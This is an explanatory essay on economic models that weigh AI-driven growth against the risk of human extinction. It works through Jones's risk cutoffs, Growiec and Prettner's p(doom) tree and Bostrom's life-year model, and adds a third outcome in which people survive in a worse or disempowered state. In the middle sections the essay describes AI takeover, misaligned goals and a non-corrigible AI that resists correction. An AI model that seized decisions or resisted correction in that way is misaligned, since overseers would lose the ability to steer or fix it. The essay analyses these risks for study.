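# Extinction or prosperity: the outcomes that economic models of AI risk leave out

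## How growth models weigh AI's benefits against human extinction

Growth economics studies why living standards rise, and how fast. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, computers and the internet did not lastingly change that rate. Advanced artificial intelligence might, because growth theorists trace long-run growth to new ideas, and machines that can do research could multiply the supply of ideas. Some of the researchers who build such machines also warn of an existential risk: an AI that is more capable than people and does not share their goals could wipe out humanity.

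A small group of economists has tried to weigh AI's benefits against the risk of extinction in one calculation. The result is usually a risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead with AI still does more good than harm on average. In most of these models, either everyone dies or everyone shares in faster growth. Other outcomes are possible, such as a badly damaged world with survivors or a rich one under a ruler whom nobody can remove, and including them may change the cutoff. The two-outcome version comes first here because models with more outcomes build on it.

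*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, uses a very simple model to weigh AI-driven growth against the risk of human extinction. The final version, *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In 2016, Jones had already modeled the trade-off between growth and lives for dangerous technologies in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner extended that work to extinction in 2020. AI adds a further problem, because the systems that could transform living standards are probably also the most likely to be dangerous, so a society cannot simply take the benefits and refuse the risk.

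In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) called the tradeoff between AI's benefits and the risk of extinction the Oppenheimer question. In the film about Oppenheimer, physicists calculate before the first atomic test whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and report that the chance is very small. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone on earth, how small would the chance of extinction have to be for AI to be worth using?

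### Utility, risk aversion and the price of a year

Jones gives the decision to a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone so as to maximise total expected welfare. "Expected" means the planner multiplies the welfare of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. To do that, the planner needs a measure of how good a person's situation is in a given year, which economists call utility. In these models, utility depends only on consumption, the goods and services a person uses that year.

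More consumption always raises utility, but by less and less: a fourth television adds less than the first. Risk aversion, written γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The name comes from gambling, because a person whose utility flattens out quickly turns down large bets, since winning would add little utility and losing would take away a lot. When γ equals 1, the case known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 is worth as much as going from $80,000 to $160,000, and utility has no upper limit. When γ equals 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the total is finite and utility stays below a fixed ceiling no matter how much consumption grows.

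The planner also has a discount rate, the percentage by which the weight of welfare falls with each year into the future. At 2%, welfare 35 years from now counts about half as much as the same welfare now.

The model also needs a value for a year of life, measured in consumption. US government agencies use a value of about $10 million per life when they decide how safe to make a road. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000. Average consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones bases all his results on that ratio.

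Jones's formula for the value of a year of life is v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c), where u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar at that level. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts utility into dollars, and dividing by c converts dollars into multiples of a year's consumption. For γ = 2, with consumption measured in units of today's US average, the utility function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Jones writes the upper limit of 7 as ū and chooses it so that v is 6 at today's US average. Death has a utility of zero, a convention that deserves its own scrutiny. An average American today has a utility of 6, and no amount of money can raise anyone's utility above 7.

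### Choosing how long to run the AI

In the first model, the planner chooses T, the number of years to use the AI. Consumption per person grows at rate g over those years, from c₀ to c = c₀ · exp(gT), while the probability that humanity is still alive falls at rate δ (delta), to exp(−δT). The model assumes that all the growth and risk occur at once, and that survivors then consume the constant amount c forever. So although T is measured in years, it is closer to an intensity of use than a length of time.

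Expected welfare is the probability of survival times the welfare of the survivors:

exp(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ

where N is the population and ρ (rho) the discount rate. Now let the AI run for one more year. The cost is a chance δ of losing every future year of life, and each of those is worth v(c) years of consumption. The gain is g, the growth in consumption, enjoyed in each of the same future years by the same N people. Population and discounting scale both sides equally, and so they cancel. In this model it makes no difference to the decision whether the planner is patient or impatient, or whether eight billion people are at stake or eight. What remains is

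v(c) = g / δ

and the planner stops when consumption has risen far enough to make this true. Jones calls g/δ the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. The stopping point exists because v rises as people get richer: the more comfortable a life is, the more consumption it would take to make up for a chance of losing it.

With growth of 10% and an extinction risk of 1% for each year of use, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, so the planner runs the AI until v, the value of a year of life, rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly v rises with consumption. Under log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4, which means that consumption has to rise 55-fold. (US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.) At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and running a 1% risk in each of those years means the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

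With γ = 2, the same formula becomes v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57. The planner runs the AI for 4.5 years before stopping, accepting a 4% chance of extinction for a 57% rise in consumption. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction. The cases differ only in the assumption about how fast people tire of extra consumption. Jones said in San Francisco that he would never accept the one-in-three chance of extinction, and so concluded that his own utility is not logarithmic.

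If the risk doubles to 2% a year, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The break-even rate is 10/6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones remarks that anybody's honest uncertainty about δ covers both 1% and 2%, which means that it covers both forty years of AI and none. The famous one-in-three risk also depends on the low end of that range. Jones does not report results for a rate of 1.6%, but his formula gives a ratio of 6.25. Log c then needs to rise by only 0.25, and the planner with log utility stops after two and a half years at a total risk of about 4%.

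The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much AI risk to accept. With γ = 2 again, v is 6 at average US consumption, and a planner acting for people at that level would not run the AI at all at the 2% rate. In a country where people consume half as much, v is 2.5, and a planner acting for them would run it for about five years, accepting a total risk of roughly 10%. For people who consume twice the US average, v is 13, and their planner would refuse even the 1% rate. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones also worries about γ, because the entrepreneurs who design these systems may tolerate much more risk than the average person.

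### A single gamble

The weak point of the first model is δ, which somebody has to supply and nobody knows. Jones's second model avoids this by working backwards to the largest risk worth taking. The planner now faces a yes-or-no choice. Without AI, the status quo, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows at 10%, or else jumps immediately to infinity, the extreme case that economists call a singularity. The price is a risk that comes once, at the moment of adoption: with probability δ, everyone dies. The planner says yes if the welfare of the AI path, multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it, beats the welfare of the status quo. The cutoff is therefore

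cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

Jones discounts future welfare at 2% a year, of which 1% is the planner's impatience, net of births, and 1% is deaths. When γ = 2, a person who stayed at the utility ceiling of 7 for ever would have a lifetime total of 7/0.02 = 350. People fall short of that ceiling by 1/c each year, where c is consumption, so the shortfall shrinks as they get richer. At 2% growth it adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so the status quo is worth 325. At 10% growth it adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.10), a little over 8, so the AI path is worth about 342. The cutoff for extinction risk is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. A singularity removes the shortfall entirely and is worth the full 350, which raises the cutoff to 7.1%.

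These two cutoffs are close together because ordinary growth already comes close to the ceiling. At 2% a year without AI, it delivers 325 of the 350 points that consumption could ever deliver. Any technology can add at most the remaining 25 by making people richer, while extinction would forfeit all 325. Seen this way, refusing infinite wealth at an 8% risk of extinction is not especially timid.

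Longer lives can raise total welfare even when there is a ceiling on how good any single year can be. Suppose that the AI that speeds up growth also cures cancer and heart disease, and that mortality falls by half, to 0.5% a year, so that life expectancy rises to 200. Future welfare is then discounted at only 1.5% a year, and the total at the ceiling rises from 350 to 7/0.015, about 467. The gain comes mostly from added years, each worth between 6 and 7 on the same scale, because the AI has not made any single year much better. With 10% growth, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk rises from 4.9% to 29.0%, and with a singularity it rises from 7.1% to 30.4%. Jones explains that mortality gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk. In his talk he said that he cares about not dying, whatever the cause, and a planner made up of such people will accept more risk of death by AI in return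 for less risk of death by cancer.

Very little of the 29% cutoff comes from growth. If AI halves mortality and growth stays at 2%, a combination that Jones does not tabulate, the AI path is worth about 438 and the cutoff is still 25.8%.

The full set of results from Jones looks like this.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
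|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The top row assumes that the ceiling is absent or very far away. If γ is 1 or less, a singularity then justifies any risk short of certain annihilation. Jones finds that unappealing, and notes that a large literature in economics uses values above 1. The figures in his lectures are sometimes lower than those in the table. For γ of 2 or 3, Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, gives 2% or less, and in San Francisco he said 2% and 0.5%. The lectures and the table show the same pattern for γ, but the table's figures come from the formula in the 2023 paper.

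The discount rate, which dropped out of the first model, matters a great deal in the second, where reducing it can lower or raise the cutoff depending on what AI does for health. Suppose the planner puts more weight on the future, so that impatience net of births falls from 1% to −0.45%, with births slightly more than offsetting impatience. For γ = 2 and a singularity without health gains, the cutoff drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it would fall to zero if future welfare kept its full weight. This is the familiar longtermist argument that no one-time gain is worth risking an endless future. With halved mortality, however, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%.

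The second number looks absurd, partly because of the particular parameter values used. Future welfare is discounted at just 0.05% a year with AI, compared with 0.55% without it. Dividing 7 by a rate so close to zero gives an enormous total, and slightly different parameters would have given a very different one. Jones raises a related concern, which is that he holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. As a check, he considers a world with the same number of births every year, no discounting, and lifespans that double. The population doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare accepts a risk of up to 50%, which is well below 91% but still not cautious.

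### What Jones claims for the numbers

Jones calls his extinction rates of 1% and 2% a year "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works. He chose the 10% growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In a standard growth model, reaching it would mean raising the growth rate of the number of researchers at least fivefold. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that tasks machines cannot yet do will hold back the acceleration for a long while, and that these same weak links may bring the dangers forward. Slower growth lowers the cutoff. If AI raises growth to 4% and does nothing for health, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 4.9% to 2.5%.

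Jones said in San Francisco that halved mortality is no firmer an assumption than 10% growth, and he described the whole exercise as a "toy model". Yet the mortality assumption raises the cutoff from a few percent to more than a quarter. The 25–30% figures therefore depend mostly on a guess about medicine, even when they are quoted as the economists' answer.

Jones names two omissions from these models, and including them would probably make the planner more careful. First, the models treat the probability of extinction as fixed, but people can reduce it by spending money on safety or by waiting. Jones took up the question of spending two years later in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). It may be best to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it will go before weighing the benefits against it. Second, the planner only adds up individual lives, so a certainty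 that 10% of the population dies is exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everybody does, because each person faces the same risk of death either way. Many people feel that the two are very different, and Jones grants that a model built on that feeling could give lower cutoffs. It would also weaken the argument from longer life, which depends on counting a death from disease the same as a death from extinction.

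Jones says at the beginning and end of his paper that he wants to see how the answer changes with the way the problem is set up. He says the paper gives no sharp answer to whether people should shut AI down. The 2024 SIEPR article includes the same warning, that none of his results is a prediction or a recommendation.

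## How the main models sort futures into good and bad

Jones's introduction mentions a fate milder than extinction, in which machines overtake people and leave them behind without killing them, but his equations omit it. A person in his model is either dead, with a utility of zero, or alive and enjoying the growth that AI brings. If an AI ran the world and kept people in modest comfort with no say in anything, anyone applying the model would have to misclassify them as either extinct or enjoying 10% growth.

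Other models of the same decision separate good futures from bad ones differently, and it isn't always obvious from their formulas how they classify a given future.

### A tree with four branching points

The longest list of futures comes from an economist who began with two. Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, described advanced AI as a filter, after which civilization will "either strongly accelerate its growth, or vanish". Two years later, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, replaced that fork with a tree. The title borrows AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The tree has four branching points, each with a probability:

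- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives in the period under study. By this Growiec and Prettner mean AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people can, without help.
- p₂ is the chance that this AI then takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃ is the chance that an AI that has taken over is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with the long-run flourishing of humankind.
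- p₄ is the chance that an AI whose goals start out right is non-corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct those goals if they drift or turn out to be mistaken.

Doom can come by two routes, through an AI that is misaligned from the start or through one that goes wrong later and resists correction. Adding the two gives

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, the misaligned route contributes 12.5% and the non-corrigible route 6.25%, for a p(doom) of about 19%. The other 81% includes a 50% chance that transformative AI never arrives and growth continues much as before, and a 25% chance that it arrives but people stay in charge, with growth that is faster than today's but not explosive. The remaining 6.25% is what Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, in which an AI with the right goals runs an economy that grows as fast as people can build computers and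 robots.

Quite different beliefs can produce the same p(doom). Growiec and Prettner made up sets of probabilities to match the public estimates of well-known figures, and they warn readers not to attribute the sets to those people. In the set matched to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, transformative AI is certain to arrive and has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of being non-corrigible. That gives a p(doom) of 19.5%, almost the same as in the one-half case. But the chance of living with very capable AI that people still control is 70%, compared with 25% in the one-half case.

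The tree also links abundance to takeover. Growiec and Prettner reason that production depends on the decisions of managers, politicians and generals, so it is held back while slow humans make them. A growth explosion therefore requires people to hand those decisions to AI. They expect competition to push firms and countries into this handover, which they expect to be irreversible.

People in the cornucopia branch can't overrule the AI any more than people in the doom branch can, but they are lucky that its goals are good. In the ordinary sense of disempowerment, where people survive but can no longer steer their society, even the best ending in the tree is a disempowered one. Growiec and Prettner put the loss of control under doom when the AI's goals are bad and under cornucopia when they are good. Their welfare totals don't count losing control to a benevolent ruler as a loss, even for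 people who would mind it.

### Five ways for a takeover to go wrong

In cornucopia, the AI solves the same problem as a benevolent planner, dividing output between investment and human consumption to maximize total discounted utility. Growiec and Prettner describe five failure modes, most of which are this problem with a mistake in it.

1. The AI does not care about people. It maximizes some other good, such as paperclips in a well-known thought experiment, and diverts all energy and materials to making it. People die at once.
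2. The AI's idea of consumption is too narrow. It values some of the things people need but not others, for example fresh water or breathable air. Providing the others is then a pure cost, so it cuts them as far as it can. If doing so needs a technology that does not exist yet, people live until the AI invents it.
3. The AI's idea of consumption is too wide and includes something lethal, such as a blissful new drug, or bacteria that are useful for making energy and deadly to humans.
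4. The side effects of growth pile up, and an AI with fixed goals does nothing about them.
5. The AI stops working. People who depend on machines they no longer understand have to rebuild by hand, possibly with primitive technology and amid violent conflict.

Three of Growiec and Prettner's five failure modes kill everyone sooner or later: an indifferent AI, an AI with too narrow an idea of consumption, and an AI that mass-produces something lethal. The other two can leave survivors. One is the side effects of growth, which include nuclear war, engineered diseases and pollution, but also damage to minds, such as the loss of purpose and social ties, or the misery of a dystopia under AI rule. The other is a shutdown of the AI, which Growiec and Prettner grant may not threaten humanity's existence, depending on how much people can rebuild. Some of the survivors could be living in a permanently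 worse world.

### The step that makes survivors worth zero

Growiec and Prettner define doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment". They follow the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential as an existential risk, including survival in a permanent and drastically worse condition. Grouping the two outcomes is reasonable for deciding which risks deserve attention, since both losses are huge and irreversible.

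The trouble starts when the definition meets the welfare calculation. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at death, and they write the expected welfare of going ahead with AI as

p₃ × 0 + (1 − p₃) × W

where W is total welfare in cornucopia. Strictly, the zero belongs to immediate extinction, which the calculation assumes for every misaligned AI. But Growiec and Prettner then compare the resulting risk cutoffs with p(doom), which by their own definition includes people who survive without power. Survivors enter the comparison as if they were dead, and the paper has no separate argument for valuing their lives at nothing.

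The calculation also leaves out one of the tree's good futures. In the tree, transformative AI under human control brings faster growth than no AI, but the calculation gives both the historical growth rate of 1.75% a year. That leaves cornucopia, extinction and the status quo, the same three outcomes that Jones compares. If controlled AI had a higher value than the status quo, the planner would tolerate somewhat more risk, because building AI could be worthwhile even without a takeover.

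### How little risk the planner accepts

Growiec and Prettner's main example has AI raising growth to 30% a year, with a discount rate of 3%. The highest acceptable chance that the AI is misaligned and kills everyone at once is then

- 45% when risk aversion is 1,
- 0.28% when risk aversion is 1.5, the value they treat as realistic,
- about 0.001%, or one in 87,000, when risk aversion is 2.

One sentence in the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table behind it gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and the paper's closing discussion also gives 0.28%. These cutoffs are far below Jones's, mostly because the two models assign different welfare levels to death.

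When utility has a ceiling, faster growth raises the cutoff only slightly. At a risk aversion of 1.5, increasing AI growth from 5% to 40% a year raises it from 0.11% to 0.30%.

Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that is certain but comes later. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts it if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. This limit is the same number in another form. At a 3% discount rate, welfare 196 years from now has 0.28% of its present weight, so losing everything after that date is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything today.

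Other variants are stricter. If the chance of extinction rises steadily as consumption grows, a planner with risk aversion of 1.5 never builds the AI. Even with log utility, the most permissive case in which the totals stay finite, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

### A yearly hazard that people can pay to reduce

In Growiec and Prettner's main example the danger comes once. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell spread it over time and let society do something about it. Their subject is dangerous technology in general, and AI is one case. The central quantity is the hazard, the chance that humanity dies out in a given year if it has survived until then. As Growiec and Prettner restate it, the formula is

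m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β

Here m is the hazard, C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume. The rest, 1 − x, goes to safety, and m̃, ε and β are constants. Growth in consumption raises the hazard, and cutting the consumed share lowers it. If both exponents are 1, doubling C doubles the hazard unless x also halves.

Humanity's chance of lasting for ever depends on the sum of all future hazards. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and no chance of surviving for ever. If the hazard starts at 0.1% and halves every 50 years, the sum is finite and the chance of surviving for ever is about 93%. Aschenbrenner and Trammell show that people can avoid eventual extinction only by pushing x toward zero fast enough, which means giving an ever larger share of output to safety.

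In Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, people do this because their lives gain value as they get richer, as in Jones's model. The hazard rate rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets's similar curve for inequality. Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth can improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the danger for a while, because it shortens the dangerous period.

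There are still only two states here, alive and extinct, but "alive" ranges from a society that consumes nearly everything it makes to one that spends nearly everything on safety. Disempowerment doesn't come up, because the people who face the danger also choose how much to spend on safety. Growiec and Prettner looked at what happens if an AI makes that choice instead. If its goals became fixed before anyone learned that growth was dangerous, it spends nothing on safety and extinction becomes certain in the long run. Losing control matters in their version only because it leads to extinction.

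### Counting the life-years of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures outcomes in years of life. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and leaves future generations for later work. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

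In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. With x as the chance of disaster, launching increases expected life-years when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%.

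Discounting also lowers the cutoff. With a yearly death rate m and a discount rate ρ, a remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. At a 3% discount rate, that is 18.2 years without superintelligence and 32.6 with it, which puts the cutoff at about 44%. Bostrom's longer models let the planner wait while safety work reduces the danger. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay at a 3% discount rate is 2.6 years.

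In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom multiplies each year of life by a quality weight, q₀ before the launch and q₁ after a successful one. The 97% cutoff rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is twice as good as today's, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good. These weights can represent better health, more money or more interesting lives. But q₁ is a single positive number that applies to everyone and never changes, so it can't describe a life worse than death, a world that is wonderful for some people and wretched for others, or a world that goes bad after a century.

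Bostrom's tables cover only lives as good as today's or better, but the formula also works for worse ones. If life after the launch were half as good as now, launching would still be worthwhile at up to a 94% risk of death, without discounting. With no risk of death, launching is worthwhile unless a year of the new life is worth less than one thirty-fifth of a year today. The formula could therefore favor launching even if a tyrant kept people healthy but miserable for 1,400 years. Discounting at 3% raises the minimum quality to 56% of today's.

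Bostrom counts only deaths as doom. He adds that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%, since such an AI might not kill everyone. That follows only if the survivors get much longer or much better lives than people have now. If they lived only the 40 more years they would have had anyway, at today's quality, any deaths would make the launch a loss. Growiec and Prettner value survivors without power at zero, while Bostrom's remark holds only if the survivors' lives are very good. Neither paper works out what those lives would be like.

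Bostrom lists tyranny among the ways a pause in AI development could backfire. He writes that a military exemption might make an AI-assisted coup more likely, and that the machinery needed to enforce a pause might push the world toward totalitarianism. Both worries are reasonable, but superintelligence could also help somebody seize power after a launch, and his calculation of the value of launching has no term for that. He does say that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

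The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds that disclaimer too convenient. He objects that Bostrom counts the well-being of people alive today but mostly leaves out other things they care about, such as future generations, and that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes the gamble. His point about preferences applies beyond his own examples. If people would give up some years of life for humanity to keep governing itself, a count of quality-weighted years will miss that preference unless q₁ includes it.

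### The four models side by side

| Model | Good state | Bad state | Disempowerment | Tyranny | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Everyone alive, with fast growth and perhaps longer lives | Everyone dead | Absent | Absent | Everyone shares in growth, though rich and poor planners choose differently |
| Growiec and Prettner | Cornucopia under a well-aligned AI | Extinction, at once or later | Part of doom if the AI's goals are bad, part of cornucopia if they are good | Misuse by people left out | Discussed, then left out of the numbers |
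| Aschenbrenner and Trammell | Survival, with part of output spent on safety | Extinction in some year | Absent, since people choose the level of safety | Absent | Absent |
| Bostrom | About 1,400 more years of life, as good as today's or better | Death | Not part of doom, and has no value of its own | Only as a danger of pausing | Covers age, health and poverty today, but not who gains from AI |

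Some of these models are less binary than the label "extinction or prosperity" suggests. Growiec and Prettner include four endings in their tree and allow for a late disaster. Aschenbrenner and Trammell let the danger rise and fall with spending. Bostrom's formula works equally well if x is the expected share of people who die, so it can cover a disaster that kills a third of humanity. One of his variants also doubles ordinary mortality before launch because of war or new weapons. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman go further by modeling a disaster that does damage without ending humanity.

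Growiec and Prettner treat inequality more carefully than their results suggest. Their general welfare function includes a parameter for how much the planner dislikes inequality, and they conclude that large numbers of people could do badly even under an AI whose goals are broadly right. Their numerical work leaves out both this parameter and misuse of AI by people. They describe both choices as conservative, meaning that the true case for caution is stronger than their figures show. That seems right, but they also value the lives of disempowered survivors at zero, which makes the planner more cautious than one who thinks those lives are worth something.

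## What a third outcome does to the arithmetic

Growiec and Prettner value survivors differently from Bostrom, but the difference matters only if it can change the planner's decision. Adding a third outcome to Jones's single gamble shows when it does. In the extended gamble, either everyone dies, everyone prospers, or people survive in some intermediate condition. Jones did not calculate any of the three-outcome figures below. Unless credited to a paper, they are new calculations from published cutoffs, mostly his, and a reader can check them by hand.

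### One more term in the cutoff

In the single gamble with γ = 2, the status quo had a lifetime welfare total of 325 and a future with 10% growth had about 342. Dividing everything by 342 puts the outcomes on a simpler scale. Prosperity scores 1, extinction scores 0, and the status quo scores 0.951, which the formulas call s. The intermediate outcome scores m. Extinction has probability δ, the intermediate outcome has probability π, and prosperity has whatever probability is left. The planner goes ahead if

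(1 − δ − π) + πm > s

and solving for δ gives the new cutoff:

cutoff = (1 − s) − π(1 − m)

The first part, 1 − s, is Jones's 4.9%. The second part is the probability of the intermediate outcome multiplied by how far it falls short of prosperity. If m is 0, the intermediate outcome counts the same as extinction, and each percentage point of its probability lowers the tolerable extinction risk by one point. If m is 0.5, each percentage point lowers it by half a point. If m is −1, meaning a future as bad as prosperity is good, each percentage point lowers it by two points.

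A third outcome can lower the cutoff even if it does no harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI changes nothing and growth stays at 2%, so that m equals s. The cutoff falls from 4.9% to 4.6%, because the planner is taking the same risk of extinction for a slightly smaller chance of prosperity.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a future half as good as prosperity. The cutoff falls by 2.5 points, from 4.9% to 2.4%. "Half as good" sounds mild, but this is a good deal worse than the present, because the status quo already scores 0.951. With Jones's utility function, a half-value future is one in which everyone lives on about $11,000 a year, with no growth, for ever. At m = −1 the same 5% chance uses up ten points, and there were only 4.9 to begin with. No extinction risk is then acceptable, and the planner would refuse the AI even if it could not kill anybody. (Whether a life can be worth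 less than death depends on where a model puts death on its scale.)

If AI halves mortality, Jones's cutoff is 29%, and the same subtraction lowers it to 26.5% for the half-value future and 19% for m = −1. The cutoff falls by as many points as it does with growth alone, but it starts much higher. So a third outcome that would eliminate the case based on growth alone does not eliminate the case based on large gains in lifespan.

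| Two-outcome cutoff | With a 5% chance of m = 0.5 | With a 5% chance of m = −1 | Chance of m = 0.5 that leaves no room for extinction risk | Chance of m = −1 that leaves no room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28% (Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1.5) | None | None | 0.56% | 0.14% |
| 1.9% (Jones, γ = 3) | None | None | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| 4.9% (Jones, γ = 2) | 2.4% | None | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| 29.0% (Jones, γ = 2, mortality halved) | 26.5% | 19.0% | 58% | 14.5% |

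In the 29% row, m is a share of prosperity, so the same world gets a lower m when prosperity is longer and better. If the $11,000 world comes without the medical gains, it is worth 37% of the long-lived prosperity, not 50%, and the cutoff is 25.9%. The difference is small here, but an m chosen for one version of the good outcome can't be reused for another.

The 29% is also less certain than it looks in the table, because it depends on how the planner values a growing population. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) kept Jones's two endings and changed only the treatment of population growth. The cutoff was 52% when AI doubled the population growth rate from 1% to 2%, and 8% when extra people also added less and less to welfare as their number rose. The 8% version has not been peer reviewed, but it is a reasonable guess at the cutoff a more cautious planner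 might choose. With that cutoff, a 5% chance of the half-value future leaves 5.5% for extinction, and a 5% chance of m = −1 leaves nothing.

### Fifty rich years and then extinction

Growiec and Prettner have published one three-outcome case of their own, in which a misaligned AI kills everyone at once, a non-corrigible AI does so after 50 years of very fast growth, and otherwise cornucopia lasts. Their intermediate outcome is a delayed extinction, but it still has a value between zero and one.

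At a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, that value is about 0.78. Consumption growth of 30% a year quickly brings people close to the utility ceiling, so nearly all of their loss comes from the years after the fiftieth, which hold e^(−0.03 × 50), or 22.3%, of the total. Growiec and Prettner report a limit of 1.24% for delayed extinction, alongside a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction. Under the three-outcome formula, subtracting that 0.003% from the 0.28% limit on immediate extinction and dividing by 0.223 gives the same 1.24%.

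A more patient planner sees much less difference between immediate extinction and extinction after fifty years. At a discount rate of 0.2% a year, fifty years hold only about a tenth of all future welfare, so m drops to roughly 0.1. The limits are then 0.080% and 0.085%, respectively. The lower discount rate moves extinction after fifty years from near the top of the scale to near the bottom, even though the events are the same.

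When risk aversion is higher, the third outcome matters even at very small probabilities. With risk aversion of 2, the planner tolerates up to about an 11.5 in a million chance of immediate extinction. When Growiec and Prettner add a 30 in a million chance that the AI turns lethal after fifty years, the tolerated chance of immediate extinction falls to 4.8 in a million.

With log utility, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 42 years after the takeover. The planner therefore prefers fifty rich years followed by extinction to the status quo (m > s in the notation above). This intermediate outcome still lowers the cutoff for immediate extinction a little, because it is worse than lasting cornucopia, but it can never by itself make the planner refuse.

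### Where the probability comes from

In Jones's gamble, every outcome other than extinction is prosperity, so any probability given to a third outcome must come from prosperity. But people who quote a p(doom) often mean something broader than extinction. If their figure already includes futures with survivors, counting those futures separately lowers the probability of extinction instead, which can shift the verdict in the opposite direction.

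Both cases appear in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes how AI could do lasting harm. The paper multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the chance that the catastrophe is existential rather than recoverable. Separating out the recoverable cases lowers the total that counts as existential. But the paper also has a branch for permanent disempowerment without catastrophe, in which people gradually lose the ability to take decisions back. A modeler who had counted that path as success would have to subtract its probability from that of prosperity.

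For the first kind of case, let d be the total probability of doom and f the part of it that people survive, with lives worth m. The planner's limit on the total becomes

cutoff for d = (1 − s) / (1 − fm)

If half of doom turns out to be survivable at half the value of prosperity, then fm is 0.25 and the tolerated total rises from Jones's 4.9% to 6.5%. If the survivors in that half instead have lives at m = −1, the tolerated total falls to 3.3%. Whether the planner should tolerate more or less risk therefore depends on whether surviving is better than dying (m above zero) or worse (m below zero), not just on whether some people survive.

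The formula also shows how good survivors' lives must be for Bostrom's 100% figure to hold. The limit on d reaches 100% when fm equals s. In his simplest model, s is 40 years out of 1,400. If a misaligned AI left half of humanity alive, the survivors would need to live 80 more years each on average, which might well be possible with superintelligent medicine. Discounting makes the condition much harder to meet. At a discount rate of 3% a year, s rises to 0.56, and with half of people dead, the survivors would need lives about 12% better than those of people after a successful launch.

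The mix of bad futures matters as well as their total probability. Take a 4% risk split evenly between extinction and a future at m = −1. The extinction half uses up two points of the planner's 4.9 and the other half uses up four, so the planner refuses. Suppose safety work then removes one percentage point of risk. If it removes a point of extinction, the total falls to five points and the planner still refuses, narrowly. If it removes a point of the worse future, the total falls to four and the planner goes ahead. In a two-outcome model, the planner would have accepted the original 4% and valued the two safety programs equally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns in general terms that preventing some catastrophes changes the mix of those that remain, so a comparison of interventions should use the full risk.

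### When utility has no ceiling

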